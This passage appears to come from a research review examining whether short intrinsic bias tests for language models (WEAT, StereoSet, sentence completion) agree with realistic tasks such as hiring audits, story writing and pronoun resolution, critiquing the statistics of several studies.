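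Cao and colleagues studied 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, rather than static embeddings. They examined toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes about gender, race and religion. They did not study occupations, so their results bear on whether bias measures agree in general but only indirectly on gender-occupation association. One of their intrinsic measures, CEAT, adapts WEAT to vectors that change with the surrounding sentence. Another, ILPS, measures how much a group word such as "woman" raises the probability of a word such as "happy" in a template. They compared both with the errors of fine-tuned toxicity and hate speech detectors, and with BOLD, a benchmark in which the model continues sentences from Wikipedia and a classifier rates the result. The comparisons with BOLD used only 12 of the models because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text.

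For gender, the eight correlations between these intrinsic and extrinsic measures ranged from −0.28 to 0.54. A separate comparison used StereoSet, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence without the stereotype. The correlations between StereoSet scores and two ratings of the BOLD text were −0.32 and −0.21, and neither was significant.

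Part of the disagreement may come from how Cao and colleagues scored the models. They used the variance of each measure across groups, reasoning that a less biased model should treat the groups more alike. Like the neutrality metric, variance does not capture the direction of bias, so a model that writes more toxic text about women can get the same score as one that writes more toxic text about men.

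The extrinsic scores also depended on the sampling temperature. When the researchers raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 on five BOLD prompts, the share of continuations that the classifier rated as negative rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. An intrinsic measure does not depend on this setting, so some of its disagreement with the extrinsic scores reflects how the text was sampled.

Delobelle and colleagues studied gender and professions, so theirs is the older study closest to the running example. They used five models from the BERT family to compare several intrinsic measures with the gap between men and women in *Bias in Bios* and with two scores based on WinoBias. The intrinsic measures included adaptations of WEAT and a template score called LPBS, which measures how strongly a profession changes the probability of a gendered word after correcting for "he" being more common than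 "she".

One adaptation of WEAT correlated strongly with *Bias in Bios*, while CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that compares the probabilities of paired sentences, was only weakly related to two of the three extrinsic measures. Overall, the researchers saw "no tangible evidence" that intrinsic bias relates to extrinsic bias. With only five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Most of the correlations with *Bias in Bios* were negative, which the paper calls expected because a higher score there means more bias. That explanation works only if higher scores on the other measures mean less bias, but a higher WEAT score, as normally defined, also means more bias.

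Another experiment by Delobelle and colleagues is more informative because it shows that intrinsic measures disagree with each other. WEAT requires a vector for each word, but BERT's vectors depend on the surrounding sentence, so researchers put the words into supposedly neutral templates such as "This is the ___". Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of professions, scored each subset with each template on one BERT model, and checked whether the templates ranked the subsets similarly by bias. When they used BERT's vector for the whole sentence, the scores from some templates correlated only weakly, and a few correlated negatively. The correlations were stronger when they used the vector for the profession itself. Since near-identical templates can give conflicting results for the same professions in the same model, a low correlation with a biography classifier is not surprising.

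The paper's recommendations are also inconsistent. The abstract recommends avoiding embedding-based measures, but the conclusion suggests combining a template measure with a particular embedding measure that had correlated with *Bias in Bios*. Both recommend testing the application itself.

### Were the measures aimed at the same bias?

One objection to these studies is that the probes they compared were not measuring the same thing. Katô and Miyao (2024) raised it against the 2020 experiment in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. The three standard WEAT lists used in that experiment test whether male words lie closer to maths than to the arts, to science than to the arts, and to career than to family. WinoBias tests whether a system associates physicians with men and secretaries with women. A model could easily have one of these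 associations without the other.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues described WinoBias and the WEAT tests as matched as directly as possible, since both use common career words. But none of the eight career words in WEAT ("executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career") is among the 40 occupations in WinoBias.

Katô and Miyao therefore ran WEAT on the WinoBias occupations, with "he" and "him" as the male words and "she" and "her" as the female words. They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias, using the same two methods as the earlier study, and trained the same kinds of application. Across both embedding algorithms and both types of WinoBias sentence, the Spearman correlations between WEAT and the WinoBias gap ranged from 0.83 to 0.91. With the original WEAT word lists, they ranged from −0.22 to 0.11.

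This reversal shows that the original result doesn't prove that word vectors are irrelevant to pronoun resolution. But the researchers changed both the words they used to score the embeddings and the words they used to make them more or less biased. They had altered the embeddings scored with the standard lists using words from those lists. For the WinoBias comparison, they used the WinoBias words and their nearest neighbours instead. Moving "nurse" towards "she" changes both the WEAT score and the input to the pronoun resolver. The high correlations therefore show that both measures respond when the vectors for the same words are altered, but not that WEAT would correctly rank embeddings whose biases arose naturally and differ by much less.

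Even when two measures rank embeddings similarly, their scores are not interchangeable. Katô and Miyao found that an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 could still produce a WinoBias gap of about 0.1 in F1, or 10 points on the scale used earlier, and they warn against replacing the applied test with WEAT. The correlation also depended on the formula. RNSB, an intrinsic measure that trains a small classifier on the word vectors, correlated with the WinoBias gap at only 0.56 to 0.67, using the same occupations and pronouns.

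Alignment helped much less with hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao ran WEAT on words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each group. For gender, the results' correlations with the detector's gaps were between −0.14 and 0.33. One explanation they offer is that hate speech is more than hateful words. A tweet can contain a slur without being abusive, so a measure of individual words misses most of what detection depends on. In WinoBias, by contrast, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is very nearly the association WEAT measures.

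If an embedding links men with hateful words, a hate speech detector should flag more tweets about men, which raises its recall for those tweets and lowers its precision. The researchers expected this pattern for gender and the corresponding one for race. All eight aligned WEAT correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign, though they are small (0.09 to 0.33 in absolute size) and only one has a p-value below 0.05. The eight results are not independent, because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions. Still, the pattern suggests that a combined score such as F1 can hide a weak relationship, because the two effects can cancel.

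Cao and colleagues had already tried alignment on language models. Their original CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, which fit sentiment better than toxicity. When they substituted toxic and non-toxic words, the gender correlation with the toxicity of BOLD text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlations with the two fine-tuned detectors rose much less, from −0.12 to 0.04 for toxicity and from −0.12 to 0.17 for hate speech. For race, restricting StereoSet and BOLD to the groups they shared moved one correlation from −0.18 to 0.08 and another from −0.08 to 0.19. Using StereoSet's sentences as generation prompts moved the first of these to 0.02. All these changes were toward agreement, but apart from the 0.91, the resulting correlations show very little of it.

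Shared material can also make agreement between probes look more general than it is. Orgad and colleagues had found that an intrinsic metric correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones, with both kinds of metric using the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed the intrinsic metric on a different dataset, and the relationship nearly vanished, with an r² of 0.025 (a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative). The new dataset may have measured a different bias, or the original agreement may have come from the shared texts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The same ambiguity affects every alignment study, because the easiest way to make two probes target the same bias is to give them the same words.

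### Prompted models

The studies so far correlate scores across embeddings or models to test whether those that look most biased on one measure also look most biased on another. *Bias after Prompting* correlates scores across occupations within one model, which addresses a different question. Suppose model A leans 80 points towards men for carpenters and 80 towards women for nurses in one task, and 40 points each way in another. Model B leans 70 points each way in the first task and 50 in the second. Within each model, both tasks link carpenters with men and nurses with women, but A is more biased than B in the first task and less biased in the second.

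The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 3 along with Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. For each of the 40 WinoBias occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose the occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this for both kinds of measure, giving the multiple-choice prompts with and without worked examples. In all four models the occupation scores correlated at 0.94 or above. (Each correlation uses five random seeds, but the probability-based scores do not vary between seeds, so the effective number of cases is closer to 40 than to 200.)

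These figures are far higher than those in the older studies, and the paper presents them as a challenge to the view that bias does not carry over from a pre-trained model to its uses. However, they show only that bias persists when the way of asking and answering changes. The model resolves the same pronouns in the same sentences throughout, and the metric stays the same, so the 0.94 is not evidence that sentence completion agrees with a different task, such as biography classification or CV rating.

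Even with the task fixed, the amount of bias changed considerably. For Llama 3 70B, the average absolute lean fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the researchers switched from probabilities to a multiple-choice prompt without examples. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 27.7 to 7.3 points on sentences that grammar can resolve but rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7, on sentences that it cannot. A researcher who wanted to know which occupations the model treats as men's would get nearly the same answer from either method, and one who wanted to know how biased the model is would not. (The paper's main table gives Mistral the same results as Llama 3 8B in all eight columns for this kind of prompt. This looks like a copying error, since other tables repeat the figures for Llama only.)

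The pattern across occupations can also change with the prompt. When the prompt began with statements that reversed a stereotype, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women, the correlation for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.98 to −0.62. For Llama 3 70B it reached −0.80, but for Falcon it stayed at 0.87. A high correlation under ordinary prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will show the same leanings under an unusual one.

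Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, gave 12 models three tasks involving the same 18 occupations. They tested all 12 models in English and Chinese, and nine of them in French as well. In the completion task, the prompt was an occupation followed by "is" and a blank, and the software forced the model to choose from a fixed list of labels such as "man" and "woman". In the other two tasks, the models wrote stories and news reports, and the researchers extracted the main character's gender. They aimed for 50 outputs from each model for every combination of language, task and occupation.

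The study used a stereotype metric adapted from Lum and colleagues and a balance metric, the share of women minus the share of men. In English, stereotype scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 for forced completion and between 0.1 and 0.4 for stories. For news reports they were close to 0, with a balance above 0.6 in favour of women. In French, the tasks differed mainly in balance. Stories leaned towards men by more than 0.4, while forced completion and news leaned towards women. In Chinese, the three tasks overlapped, with most stereotype scores between 0.2 and 0.7.

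A researcher working only in Chinese might thus conclude that the task hardly matters, and one working only in English that it matters enormously. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources, showed that the effect of the task depended on the language for both metrics. After allowing for the other factors, this interaction accounted for an estimated 50 per cent of the variance in balance and 28 per cent of the variance in stereotype.

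Some of the association may remain in the English news result even though the stereotype score is near 0, because the metric averages over eight occupations associated with women and ten associated with men. If the score were exactly 0 and the balance 0.6, the share of women would exceed the share of men by about 0.68 in the female-associated occupations and 0.54 in the male-associated ones. Female characters would be preferred in both groups, but more strongly in the female-associated occupations.

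Forced choice may also exaggerate the contrast, because a low temperature can magnify a mild preference for "man" and the model cannot leave the gender open. In the stories and news reports, characters whose gender the researchers could not identify still count in the total, which pulls both scores towards 0. The drop from 0.8 to 0.1 is therefore partly due to different scoring rules.

Feng and colleagues provide good evidence that the task changes the average amount of stereotyping. Their main analysis compares only averages, so it does not test convergent validity.

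None of these studies directly compares sentence completion with occupation classification over the same occupations in current prompted models. Delobelle and colleagues come closest, using template scores and *Bias in Bios*, but they cover only five models, all from the BERT family. A researcher could easily run the comparison by having each model complete a sentence about each of the 28 occupations in *Bias in Bios* and classify the biographies, then correlating the completion scores with the gaps in true positive rates.

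Such a study would probably find substantial agreement across occupations, because both scores tend to track the percentage of women in each job. In results described earlier, that percentage correlated at 0.90 with the leanings of word vectors and at 0.85 with the gaps in *Bias in Bios*. If two scores had those correlations over the same set of occupations, they would have to correlate with each other at 0.53 or more. The actual figures come from different occupations and different systems, so this is only a guide to what to expect. Correlating the scores across many models would be a harder test, and a more useful one for somebody choosing between models.

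The table lists the comparisons. For the study by Cao and colleagues, it gives the gender results only.

| Study | Tasks or measures compared | Unit correlated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | WEAT with pronoun resolution and hate speech detection | Altered word embeddings | Moderate positive correlation for pronouns with word2vec; no consistent correlation elsewhere |
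| Katô and Miyao | WEAT with pronoun resolution, same occupations | 45 altered embeddings | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Katô and Miyao | WEAT with hate speech detection, aligned words for gender | 45 altered embeddings | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| *Choose Your Lenses* | Intrinsic and extrinsic metrics on different datasets | Language models | r² of 0.025 |
| Cao and colleagues | CEAT and ILPS with toxicity and hate speech detection and generated text | 19 models (12 for generated text) | −0.28 to 0.54 |
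| Cao and colleagues | CEAT with toxic words, compared with the three toxicity and hate speech measures | 19 models (12 for generated text) | 0.04, 0.17 and 0.91 |
| Delobelle and colleagues | Template and vector measures with biography classification and pronoun resolution | Five models | Mixed, with no clear overall relationship |
| *Bias after Prompting* | Pronoun resolution from word probabilities and from multiple-choice answers | 40 occupations within each of four models | 0.94 or above, with the task unchanged |
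| Feng and colleagues | Forced completion, stories and news reports | None; compares the average scores of 12 models (nine in French) | Averages differ by task, and the difference depends on the language |

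## Do short tests predict bias in realistic use?

People often rely on short bias tests when choosing a language model for longer tasks, such as writing lessons or screening applicants. There is little evidence that these tests predict bias in those tasks. In the experiment closest to the running example, choosing a model by its short-test scores worked about as well as choosing at random, though the experiment was too small to prove such tests useless. A model can link surgeons with men on a short test and still favour women when screening job applicants. Two realistic tasks can also give opposite results.

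### Stories, personas and language exercises

Lum and colleagues call standard benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived scenarios to elicit a simplified link between a group and an answer. They offer the writing tasks described earlier (bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for English learners) as a step toward evaluations based on realistic use and tangible effects. Designers consult user profiles, or personas, when they plan a product, so a skewed set could affect whose needs they consider. A skewed set of exercises could teach learners a social norm along with the grammar. The researchers did not validate the tasks with practitioners or measure any effect on readers. They advise teachers who are worried about gender balance to test their own intended use.

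The first version of the study, from February 2024, covered seven models: the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and four sizes of Flan-PaLM. The researchers gave each model short tests, measuring stereotype on WinoBias and neutrality and skew on completions of phrases such as "accountant is". They then computed the same three metrics for each writing task, which made nine realistic comparisons. All the tests used the 40 WinoBias occupations.

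Among the three sizes of Llama model, the 13-billion-parameter one looked least biased on all three short tests. But it was least biased in only two of the nine realistic comparisons: neutrality in the language exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. Picking a size at random would identify the least biased model in three of the nine on average.

Three model sizes are too few to establish much. If the nine comparisons were independent, a random choice would be right at most twice about 38 per cent of the time, and a test that was right half the time would do just as badly in about 9 per cent of experiments. The comparisons are not independent, because each set of texts supplies three of them. The short tests also agreed on one model, so the count of two correct choices depends entirely on what that model happened to write.

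Lum and colleagues changed the design for the final version, published in July 2025. They dropped WinoBias, computed all three short scores from the completions, and added GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B to the writing tasks. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model is now least biased in three of the nine comparisons, the number expected by chance. Among all seven models with short-test scores, the short test never identifies the least biased one. Random guessing would average 1.3 correct choices out of nine and would get none right about a quarter of the time.

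These counts also depend on a questionable rule. For skew and stereotype, the researchers treat the lowest value as the least biased even when it is negative. A model that wrote only about women would have a skew of −1 and would rank as less biased than one that wrote about men and women equally.

The final version also reports rank correlations between the short test and each writing task:

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
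|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations in the table average 0.12. Lum and colleagues could not obtain next-word probabilities for GPT-4 or Mixtral, so the table covers only seven models. With seven models, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and the highest value in the table, 0.57, is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.9. The short test is therefore unlikely to rank models almost perfectly, but these results can't show whether it is useless or moderately good.

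The model rankings from the writing tasks did not agree with one another either. Averaged over the three metrics, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. These figures include all nine models, which is still a small number. If they are roughly right, a parent could not use the persona results to choose a model for bedtime stories, even though both tasks are realistic.

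Results for individual occupations are more favourable to the short test than the paper suggests. For the three Llama models, the researchers rewrote each prompt in ten ways and correlated the scores across the 40 occupations. They describe the correlations as mostly close to zero. Yet when both sides are averaged over all ten wordings, the nine correlations for skew run from 0.33 to 0.66, and each is individually significant. Both kinds of test put carpenters and construction workers at the male end and housekeepers and receptionists at the female end. (Oddly, the correlations fall sharply, and several turn negative, when one side uses a single wording and the other uses ten. That is hard to square with the higher figures.)

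The occupation-level correlations for stereotype look worse, especially for bedtime stories, where they are −0.65, −0.35 and −0.20. A general lean towards one gender could produce these negative correlations. Suppose a model's completions lean towards men in every job and its stories lean towards women in every job. Carpenters would then have a high stereotype score in the completions and a low one in the stories, and nurses the reverse, even if both tests agreed that carpenters are more male than nurses. Skew avoids this problem because it always subtracts the female share from the male share.

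### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. The nearest equivalent is *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025), which turns BBQ questions into story openings in English and Korean and replaces the character descriptions with neutral placeholders. Ten models continued the stories, and the researchers measured how often the resulting stories were neutral or biased. The results were inconsistent with those from multiple-choice BBQ.

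*MIRAGE* (2026) examines a different bias, against Muslims, in six models, and its results suggest that short tests could miss many problematic prompts. Across prompts, the rank correlation between scores was 0.61 for plain completions and answers that followed written reasoning, but only 0.34 for plain completions and decisions the models made while acting as agents. About 38 per cent of the prompts that produced a large gap between groups in the agents' decisions had produced little violent content in the completions, so a developer who used completions to choose which prompts to examine further would have missed them.

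### Hiring audits

Hiring is the realistic use that researchers have studied most, and the early audits found little gender bias. Armstrong and colleagues saw only very small differences when GPT-3.5 rated CVs, but the result changed with the task. When they had the same model write CVs for men's and women's names, it gave the women occupations with less experience.

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, tested GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude on matching CVs to job categories. The workshop version, *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models* (2023), reports that the models were robust to race and gender but differed in how they handled pregnancy and political affiliation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* objects that the CVs came from the web and varied in education, experience and skills, which makes the effect of a name hard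 to isolate. That would matter less if every CV appeared under every name. A more basic limitation is that each CV has a correct category. A CV full of classroom experience belongs under teaching whoever wrote it, so a model could sort every CV correctly and still prefer men when deciding whom to interview.

In *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models*, GPT-4 gave equal ratings to cover letters it had written itself. Rating letters is closer to a hiring decision than sorting CVs is, but using the same model to write and rate them could hide a difference. If GPT-4 described women as warmer and men as more decisive, but rated both styles equally, the scores would match even though a human recruiter might prefer one style.

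Later audits have mostly found clear gaps, but in both directions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 6,007 entry-level job postings and pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and asked each model for a one-word decision on a phone screening. Of the twelve models released since 2024, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference with Japanese CVs. CVs with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203), and the gap was significant for all five models except Llama 3.3 70B. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that women were 14.46 per cent more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

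By contrast, most of the models that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested chose the man more often than the woman, particularly for better-paid jobs. The share of callbacks that went to women ranged from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) ranked CVs by how similar their vectors were to those of job descriptions. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9 per cent of the tests and women's in 11.1 per cent.

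The most recent audit shows that whether short tests predict bias in realistic use can depend on which output a researcher examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills the same. Five models read every version in the role of an ordinary recruiter and again in the role of a senior HR expert. The models estimated a salary, listed ten suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

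The male version received the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The job lists differed much less systematically, with only a small tilt towards management jobs for men. The recommendations for women used more words about warmth and fewer about agency, largely repeating descriptions the researchers had put in the CVs. An auditor who examined only the job lists would have reported a much smaller problem than one who examined only the salaries.

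| Audit | What the models did | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rated CVs | Men, slightly, under one prompt; not significant |
| Veldanda and colleagues | Matched CVs to job categories | Neither |
| *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* | Judged cover letters | Neither |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Accepted or rejected applicants for a phone screening | Women in ten of 13 models, men in one |
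| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Scored Japanese CVs | Women |
| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Decided whether to hire | Women |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Chose between a man and a woman | Men in most models |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked CVs by vector similarity | Men in most tests |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salaries | Men |

The choice of model does not fully explain these differences. GPT-3.5 showed no clear gender gap in the audits by Armstrong and Veldanda and their colleagues, favoured men in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, and gave men higher salaries in the audit by Keita and colleagues. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five models, including GPT-3.5, assessed about 361,000 invented CVs and systematically favoured women. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, so some of the variation may still come from the model.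 But the audits also differ in the CVs, the jobs, the prompt and the kind of answer requested, and whether a model rates one candidate or chooses between two can itself affect the result.

### How a model can link surgeons with men and favour women

A model can favor female applicants overall and still stereotype surgeons as male, because a rating can reflect both. Suppose a model adds 3 points to every woman's score, but its gender-occupation association also subtracts 1 point from women who apply to be surgeons and adds 1 point for women who apply to be nurses. Women then lead by 2 points for surgery and by 4 for nursing, so the stereotype reduces their lead in surgery but doesn't eliminate it. Word linking would detect only the stereotype, and an audit that averaged the two jobs would detect only the preference.

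Two studies fit this account. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that women's overall share of callbacks varied enormously between models, while callbacks still followed occupational stereotypes. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made female characters more common in OLMo 3's stories, but carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women. Neither study included the most direct check, which would be to give the same models a word-linking test and a CV audit over the same occupations.

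The source of the general preference is less clear. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* attributes it to post-training, because the one model from 2023 favoured men and later ones mostly favoured women. One older model is weak evidence of a trend, especially since the VoxDev experiment found a preference for women in a group that included GPT-3.5. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also compares finished models, not stages of training. Gadhia and colleagues did compare stages, and found only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones in the text used for the first stage of post-training, too few to explain the change in the stories.

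Different parts of post-training may also have opposing effects on bias. Some developers use a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce the better ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that purpose-built reward models preferred gender and profession stereotypes, regardless of their rank on a standard benchmark. Models trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers showed almost no such preference. A developer who relied on a stereotyped reward model might strengthen the association between gender and profession while other parts of post-training raised women's scores. The study measured the scoring models, not the models trained with them, so it does not show that this happens.

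Another explanation is that models infer the women are better qualified. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* gives some evidence against this. The researchers asked models both whether to hire each candidate and how qualified the candidate was, and the gap between men and women was much larger for hiring. If higher ratings of women's ability were the main cause, the two gaps should have been closer in size. However, the two answer scales may differ in sensitivity, which would weaken this comparison.

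Morehouse and colleagues' hypothesis that developers have trained the bias out of hiring tasks would explain equal scores, but it does not by itself explain a preference for women. The idea that a detailed CV leaves less room for a stereotype does not by itself explain that preference either. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The simpler test had shown less bias than the realistic one, and researchers testing for stereotypes would not look for bias in this direction.

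Keita and colleagues tested whether the salary gap came partly from how the applicants were described. Their male and female CVs had different names, titles and pronouns, but the men's also included words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these ways. In a separate experiment on 300 CVs, the researchers varied the two kinds of cue independently, using four models in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so the gap partly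 reflects a preference for certain qualities in applicants.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Tests that agree with one another can still fail to predict behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2025) tested 17 models with three questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. The first measures both hostile sexism (the belief that women want to control men) and benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection). The second measures racism towards Black Americans, and the third measures how much a person values moral principles such as fairness and authority. The models answered on a scale, for example from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

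The researchers first tested three relationships that earlier studies had found in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Respect for authority was associated with more benevolent sexism (0.43), and concern for fairness with less hostile sexism (−0.37). All three correlations have the expected sign, which the paper presents as evidence of convergent validity. But none is significant in an ordinary two-sided test, which requires a correlation of about 0.48 with 17 models. The questionnaires also share a format, so some of the agreement could come from how each model uses rating scales.

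They then compared each questionnaire with an applied task, leaving out one model that could not follow the instructions:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers compared how often the letters used gender-stereotyped words.
- For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to large US cities, and the researchers compared how well off those neighbourhoods were.
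- For morality, the models advised people on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the value in question.

The correlations between the questionnaires and the applied tasks were either weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to behave worse in the tasks, and someone choosing a model by its questionnaire score could have picked one of the worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in women's reference letters. In the housing task, larger models within a family tended to give more unequal recommendations despite lower racism scores.

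Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. They also suspect that the rating scales are unreliable, since many models changed their answers when the order of the options was reversed. The paired tests may also have measured different things. A model could reject the claim that women are too easily offended and still use different adjectives for men and women. Psychologists have linked people's scores on this sexism questionnaire to harsher evaluations of female job applicants, but that link need not hold for models.

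### The case for short tests

Short tests are still useful, partly because they take little computation. The completion test in Lum and colleagues' study needs 40 prompts per model and has no sampling error. The study's writing tasks required 3,600 texts for each Llama model and 7,680 for each Flan-PaLM model. Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400 requests, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi made about 40 million. A developer can run a short test on every new version of a model, which would be impractical with an audit of that size.

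Short tests also make it easier to identify a cause. If two prompts differ only in a pronoun, the pronoun causes any systematic difference between the answers. Realistic materials tend to vary in several ways at once, as real CVs do, so Keita and colleagues needed a second experiment to separate the effect of names from that of descriptions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) proposes a more realistic alternative to fixed templates but acknowledges that templates are relatively easy to use and good at finding specific biases. It argues that tests with fixed answers cannot capture the variety of real conversations.

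Realistic tests also have limited coverage because, as Morehouse and colleagues point out, people use language models for too many purposes to test them all. A developer who replaced sentence completion with bedtime stories would have a better test of bias in bedtime stories but, going by Lum and colleagues' figures, would learn almost nothing about bias in personas. A realistic test helps only when it resembles the particular use, and the developers of a general-purpose model do not know most of its uses in advance.

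Lum and colleagues expect standard benchmarks to remain useful. One reason they give is that complicated prompts require a model to make judgements about language, so a poor answer may not reflect what the model has learned. Although they use the phrase "trick tests", they advise only against relying on standard benchmarks to choose a model for a real application. A short test can still show which occupations a model associates with men, and so which occupations to examine first in a realistic test. An employer who wants to know whether a model will treat applicants fairly needs to test it on applications, with the same instructions and kind of output that recruiters will use.

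## How far do wording, directness and answer options change the result?

Small changes to a prompt can shrink a bias score to almost nothing or reverse its sign, even when the model and the task stay the same. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* reports that putting the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question cut one model's score from 0.85 to 0.24. Probes also differ in whether they ask about a stereotype openly, whether the model may decline to choose, and how they signal a person's gender. Any of these differences can produce a disagreement between two probes that seems to come from their tasks.

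### Direct and indirect measurement in people

The simplest way to measure a person's prejudice is to ask them about it, which psychologists call self-report. Its main weakness is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. Someone who would hesitate to hire a woman as an engineer may still agree on a questionnaire that women make good engineers.

Indirect measures try to avoid this problem by not asking for an opinion. The Implicit Association Test, which inspired WEAT and word assignment, measures how fast people sort words. Someone who sorts faster when men's names share a key with career words than with family words is said to associate men with careers, whatever they say about equality. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, describe such measures as likely to be free of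 social desirability because they bypass deliberation. They also acknowledge that psychologists' findings are mixed on how well implicit bias predicts behaviour.

Psychologists call the attitudes that people report explicit bias and the associations that indirect tests pick up implicit bias. These terms probably do not have the same meaning for a language model. A person gives an opinion in one case and a reaction time in the other, but a model produces text in both. When it writes "Ben" beside "office", the choice is as explicit as any answer to a questionnaire. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with human ones and say that indirect measurement implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states. Their preprint called the word-assignment probe "LLM Implicit Bias", but the published paper calls it the "LLM Word Association Test", which describes it better.

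"Direct" and "indirect" are safer terms because they describe the prompt. A direct prompt asks the model whether it accepts a stereotype, and an indirect one gives the model a chance to follow the stereotype but doesn't name it. Post-training may affect answers to the two kinds of prompt differently. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training increased racial bias in word-association answers, although the models looked unbiased on direct tests.

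### Models that reject stereotypes and still reproduce them

Bai and colleagues began with GPT-4, which showed little bias on standard tests. Across 70 hypothetical decisions, for example, it said yes to 90.3 per cent of requests about women and 89.5 per cent of requests about men when the prompt stated the person's gender. They then gave word-assignment prompts to eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of the Llama 2 chat model. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and the answers from the models as a group matched 19 of them.

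Scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no stereotypical leaning. With the original wording, the average across models was 0.36 for linking men with careers and women with family, 0.30 for linking men with science and women with the humanities, and 0.26 for linking men with power. Scores vary greatly between models and wordings. The table gives the career scores for the original prompt and two variations, taken from Bai and colleagues' supplement.

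| Model | Original wording | First variation | Second variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 and the two Claude models score high with every wording, but Llama 2 70B's score varies. It looks unbiased and scores below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the original wording, but scores far above GPT-3.5 Turbo with the second variation. A researcher who had used only one prompt could have reported either result. The results with the original wording also do not fully support the published claim that all eight models reproduced the link between boys and science, because the 95 per cent intervals for Alpaca 7B and the two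 smaller Llama 2 models include 0.

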